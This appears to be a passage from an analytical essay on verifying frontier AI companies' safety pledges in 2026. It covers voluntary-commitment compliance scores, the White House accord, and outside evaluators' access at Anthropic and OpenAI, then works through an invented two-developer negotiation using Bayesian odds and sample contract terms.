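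A counterpart should therefore agree with the developer in advance on what the promise covers and who decides whether it has been broken. The counterpart should also look for escape clauses like the one in OpenAI's framework, which since April 2025 has let the company adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

### How often companies keep voluntary commitments

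*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, by Wang, Huang and colleagues, provides the most systematic count, covering promises that 16 companies made in 2023 and 2024. It splits eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had a program for detecting insider threats. The researchers searched for evidence that each company had itself published by the end of 2024.

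The average score was 54%. OpenAI had the highest, at 83.3%, and Apple the lowest, at 13%, though Apple had signed only in July 2024. Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model. They averaged 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

A zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence that a company kept a promise, which doesn't show that the company broke it. A company may have good reasons to keep quiet about its security, and some of the companies hardly develop models at all, so they had few weights to protect. The scores also don't measure how much the promises changed anyone's behavior, since a company that already tested its models before 2023 would get full credit for continuing.

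The results are more informative about *q*. More than a year after most of the companies had signed, outsiders with time and a careful method could confirm only about half of the promises. Not For Private Gain had the same difficulty with OpenAI's restructuring promises in 2026. According to Gallagher, the International AI Safety Report 2026 found that 12 companies had published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, but that outside assessments of whether the companies followed them were still limited.

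Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, stating what they did to meet it and whether they would have done it anyway. The regulator that accepted 6 weeks now in return for 12 weeks later could require this report in its agreement, due before the next model is ready.

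## A worked check of the safety pledges of September 2026

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive called for the whole industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors, which could outrun people's ability to understand and control it. His plan has three steps. First, each leading developer would give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access, so they could check how it trains its models and whether it keeps its safety promises. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on common standards and limits on the pace of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else.

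Amodei made a constraint claim about the second step when he wrote that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support. The claim does fairly well on the five questions. US antitrust law is public, and it forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, which could include an agreement to delay products. But it doesn't stop a developer from slowing down alone or admitting evaluators. Developers can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge a particular plan. The letter doesn't prevent private lawsuits, but a developer that cites antitrust law should be able to say whether it has asked for a letter. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected the slowdown, so wider government support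 looks doubtful.

Sam Altman replied the same day, saying that OpenAI would also give evaluators employee-level access. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither man endorsed the whole plan, and Musk did not promise anything.

On September 29 six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed, as did OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists the accord's four layers of oversight. Each company would monitor its models during training and deployment, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an independent external auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee make sure that problems get fixed.

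The accord is one page long and not legally enforceable, though Trump called it "morally binding", according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign, so two of the companies a developer is most likely to blame for its limits have promised nothing under the accord. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the accord names no common auditor or testing method. The accord also doesn't require employee-like access, so a developer could comply with it while breaking the promise that Amodei and Altman made on September 12.

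### Who has let evaluators in

On October 15, Anthropic announced its first arrangement in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can demand narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question in public.

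METR still has no access to customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Only the customer data is likely to depend on other people's consent, because Anthropic's customers may have contracts that protect it. Anthropic can waive its own legal privilege, though this could hurt it in a lawsuit, and it can show its architecture to anyone unless a contract forbids it. If Anthropic told a counterpart that it "can't" show METR the architecture, it would most likely mean that it doesn't want to.

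Anthropic gives its other evaluators less favorable terms. It plans three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest tier need its approval to publish. SecureBio, which is reviewing the part of a risk report about chemical and biological weapons, is in that tier. A counterpart told "we have independent evaluators" should ask which tier they are in.

A separate METR study shows how much redaction can matter. METR reported in November that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote "We redacted a lot", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR as saying that the redactions included some of the findings that most informed its conclusions about risk. Anthropic had the right to redact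 any nonpublic information in that study, according to a German translation of METR's summary in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*. The October terms on redaction are narrower, at least on paper.

OpenAI followed on November 16, naming METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The four research groups will get "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including source code and training data, according to the announcement as quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

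The word "some" matters because OpenAI can limit what the assessors see. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo on grounds of technical infeasibility, security risks or intellectual property, and that it chooses which employees Apollo may talk to. Transluce can use only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) says the program appears "much more restrictive" than what Altman promised.

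Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of assessors but concluded that OpenAI had not met Altman's pledge of September 12. He noted that OpenAI presented the program as part of its commitments under the White House accord and did not mention the pledge. OpenAI may well be keeping the accord even if it has not met the pledge, which is a good reason to write down the exact promise before checking whether a company kept it. OpenAI has not withdrawn the pledge and could still use the pilot as a first step towards fulfilling it.

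OpenAI did give Apollo Research one useful right. According to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), its six-person team will work inside OpenAI for four months and may publicly describe the conditions and limits of its work. If OpenAI withheld something important, Apollo could presumably report that there was a gap.

In these accounts, neither developer blames a board, an investor or a compute provider for the limits on access. Reuters reports that both wanted considerable control over what evaluators publish because they feared leaking trade secrets. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likewise thinks that protecting intellectual property made the original promise expensive and annoying to keep. A developer can choose to accept that expense and annoyance.

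Embedded evaluators may not help much in checking a developer's claim that its board, investors or compute providers limit what it can promise. *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, in The Indian Express, reports that Amodei expects the evaluators to check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows the practices it claims to follow. Those practices concern training, deployment and safeguards, so a counterpart would have to ask separately for investor agreements and board minutes, as with other safety audits.

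### What Anthropic has done alone

Anthropic warned investors in its October prospectus that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and reduce its revenue, as quoted in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. On thezvi's reading, Anthropic also told them that it would lose to its rivals if it failed to use AI to improve AI, which it calls "closing the loop". Both are reasons for Anthropic not to want to slow down alone, but neither prohibits it from doing so.

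In the same filing, Anthropic disclosed that it had "recently" chosen to delay pretraining, the long first stage of training, for a new model "for more than a month" so that it could better protect the model against theft. On November 30, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) described several voluntary steps that Anthropic hoped "to formalize over time", including a delay of at least six weeks in pretraining the next model, from November to January. Tech Trenches takes this to be the delay in the prospectus, which seems right. If so, the month-long pause that made headlines in October was this delay, and the suspension of some reinforcement learning in August was separate.

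So Anthropic has slowed part of its work without waiting for its rivals, though thezvi read the prospectus as suggesting otherwise. It also held back its Mythos model from February to June, which Amodei thinks probably lost it "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to Tech Trenches. If Anthropic later claimed that its investors would accept only a six-week delay, a counterpart could ask how they responded to the four-month one, though Anthropic had no public shareholders then.

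Public shareholders have not visibly objected so far. Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading on the day of Amodei's second essay, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy the shares that day, and anyone who had read the prospectus already knew about a delay. The rise is therefore weak evidence that investors don't mind waiting, but it doesn't support a claim that they would punish a six-week delay.

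A stronger objection, from Tech Trenches, is that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see training begin. Tech Trenches accepts that legal liability for the prospectus is some reason to believe that Anthropic moved the date. Outsiders still can't tell whether Anthropic would have been ready in November anyway. METR might be able to find out if its access extends to internal schedules.

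Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that small-scale research continued during the delay and that Anthropic will extend the delay if safety and security have not improved enough by January, but Anthropic decides what is enough.

Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make future models more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers this hopelessly inadequate. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that AI needs six more generations to reach a dangerous level, in which case the waits would total only 84 days. Amodei wants a law that requires 60 to 90 days for each model. The gap between 14 and 60 days roughly indicates how much longer Anthropic would wait if its competitors had to do the same, although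 Amodei calls the 14-day wait an experiment and says it may grow.

### The pledges side by side

The table applies the questions about documents, waivers and end dates to each pledge.

| Pledge | Whose consent it needs | What document shows it | Who could withdraw it | When it ends | What an outsider can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's evaluators | Anthropic and each evaluator | Anthropic's summary of METR's terms | Probably Anthropic alone | No date announced | METR's reports, and any redactions it disputes |
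| OpenAI's evaluators | OpenAI and each assessor | Announcements by OpenAI and the assessors | OpenAI, at the latest when the pilot ends | After four months for Apollo | Public reports, and Apollo's account of its limits |
| White House accord | Each company, and its board for the oversight committee | One signed page | Any company, with no legal penalty | No date reported | Whether a company names an evaluator and a committee |
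| Anthropic's training delay | Anthropic | The prospectus and Amodei's essay | Anthropic | January 2027 or later | What Anthropic reports, unless METR confirms it |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Anthropic | Amodei's essay | Anthropic | No date announced | The same |
| Coordinated slowdown | Rival developers, and governments for some forms | None | Nobody has agreed to it yet | Not applicable | Nothing yet |

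The other two questions are what a pledge covers and whether anyone would enforce it. The evaluator agreements and the accord don't require anyone to slow down. METR cannot stop a training run, and its main sanction is to publish what it finds. Anthropic apparently needs no outsider's permission to drop its own pledges, just as it needed none in February to drop its promise to pause. The board committee is the only part of the accord that managers can't deliver alone, so a counterpart could ask for the board resolution that creates it. Anthropic and OpenAI already have safety committees that might take on the work.

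### Twelve weeks or six

None of the September pledges is a contract between two rivals, so we use a made-up case to show how such a contract might work. Two developers, Alder and Birch, are each about to train a new model. Alder proposes that both wait 12 weeks. Birch replies that its largest investor will allow only 6.

All the figures here are assumptions. Alder initially puts the chance that the limit is real at 0.4. Its outside lawyers then check Birch's agreement with the investor. Such a check passes 90% of true claims. It also passes 20% of false ones, because a company can sometimes produce a clause that looks relevant but isn't.

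Out of 100 claims like Birch's, 40 are true and 60 are false. The check passes 36 of the true ones and 12 of the false ones, so 36 of the 48 that pass are true, or 75%. If a second, independent check has the same error rates, it passes 32.4 of those 36 and 2.4 of the 12, so about 93% of the claims that pass both checks are true.

The calculation is easier with odds. A pass is 0.9/0.2 = 4.5 times as likely for a true claim as for a false one, so each pass multiplies the odds by 4.5. A failure multiplies them by 0.1/0.8, or one eighth.

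| Result | Odds that the limit is real | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 2 to 3 | 0.40 |
| First check fails | 1 to 12 | 0.08 |
| First check passes | 3 to 1 | 0.75 |
| First passes, second fails | 3 to 8 | 0.27 |
| Both pass | 27 to 2 | 0.93 |

On the same assumptions as in the regulator's case, Alder should insist on 12 weeks when the probability is below 0.5. Without a check, it would insist and get 7.2 weeks on average. With one check, it would settle for 6 weeks after a pass and insist after a failure, which gives an average of about 8.6 weeks. A second check raises the average to 9.0 weeks. Most of the gain comes from the first check, but the second is still worth doing because it takes only a letter and a few days.

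The second check helps this much only if its mistakes have different causes from those of the first. Suppose Birch's managers chose the pages that the lawyers read, and the second check is a law firm's opinion based on facts from the same managers. A lie that the lawyers missed will probably get past the firm too. If the second check always repeats the first result, the probability stays at 0.75. If it repeats that result half the time and is independent the other half, passing the second check raises the probability to about 0.83.

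A letter from the investor would not depend on Birch's managers, but the investor may want the bluff to succeed. A statement it made to its own shareholders before the talks began would be more independent, because it had no reason then to support Birch's story.

Alder should also check how its answer changes with the assumptions. If half of all false claims passed the document check, a pass would raise the probability only to about 0.55, which is barely enough to settle on. If Alder started with a probability of 0.1, one pass would raise it to 0.33, and Alder would need the second. Of these assumptions, Alder has the most influence over the rate at which false claims pass, which it can lower by insisting on the whole agreement instead of selected pages.

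### Terms for Alder and Birch

Suppose both checks pass and Alder accepts 6 weeks. Alder still needs protection in case the investor changes its mind or the claim was false. The two companies could agree on terms like the following, whose dates are invented for this example.

1. Neither company will begin a training run above an agreed size before February 15, 2027. Both have given an auditor their original plans, which show a start on January 4.

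2. Birch will show Alder's outside lawyers, in confidence, the clause that limits the delay, together with its definitions and every amendment, waiver and side letter.

3. The investor will confirm directly to Alder, in a letter signed by a named executive, that it can refuse a longer delay and that it did so when Birch asked. Birch will warrant that it did not request the limit for use in these talks.

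4. Birch and the investor will each notify Alder of any waiver, amendment or expiry within two business days.

5. The allowance for Birch's limit ends when the clause expires, or on June 30, 2027, if that is earlier. Birch can extend it only by providing fresh proof under terms 2 and 3. It may not agree to a new limit in the meantime.

6. If the limit lapses before February 15, both companies will wait until March 29, which makes 12 weeks. If it lapses later, both will delay their next large training run by an extra 6 weeks. If the limit was never real, Birch alone must do so.

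The first term addresses the objection to Anthropic's delay, because someone outside the company sees the planned date before it changes. Both companies could use the same auditor. *Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier proposal, includes a version in which a single auditor tests several developers' models and all the developers pause if any model fails.

The fifth and sixth terms have to work together. If Birch loses another 6 weeks when the investor grants a waiver, Birch will hope that the investor never grants one, and may tell the investor so. An end date reduces that temptation because the allowance then expires without a waiver. The ban on new limits stops Birch from renewing the clause in June.

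These terms also make it less risky for Alder to believe Birch. If there is a 30% chance that the extra 6 weeks fall due, and Alder values them as much as the first 6, settling is worth 6 + 0.3 × 6 = 7.8 weeks. Alder should then insist on 12 weeks only if it puts the chance that the limit is real below 0.35. Its starting estimate was 0.4, so it could have settled on these terms before the lawyers read anything.

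As with any promise between two developers, a government should sign too, so that Alder and Birch can't cancel the agreement by themselves. The two companies should also send the draft to the Justice Department before either delays anything.
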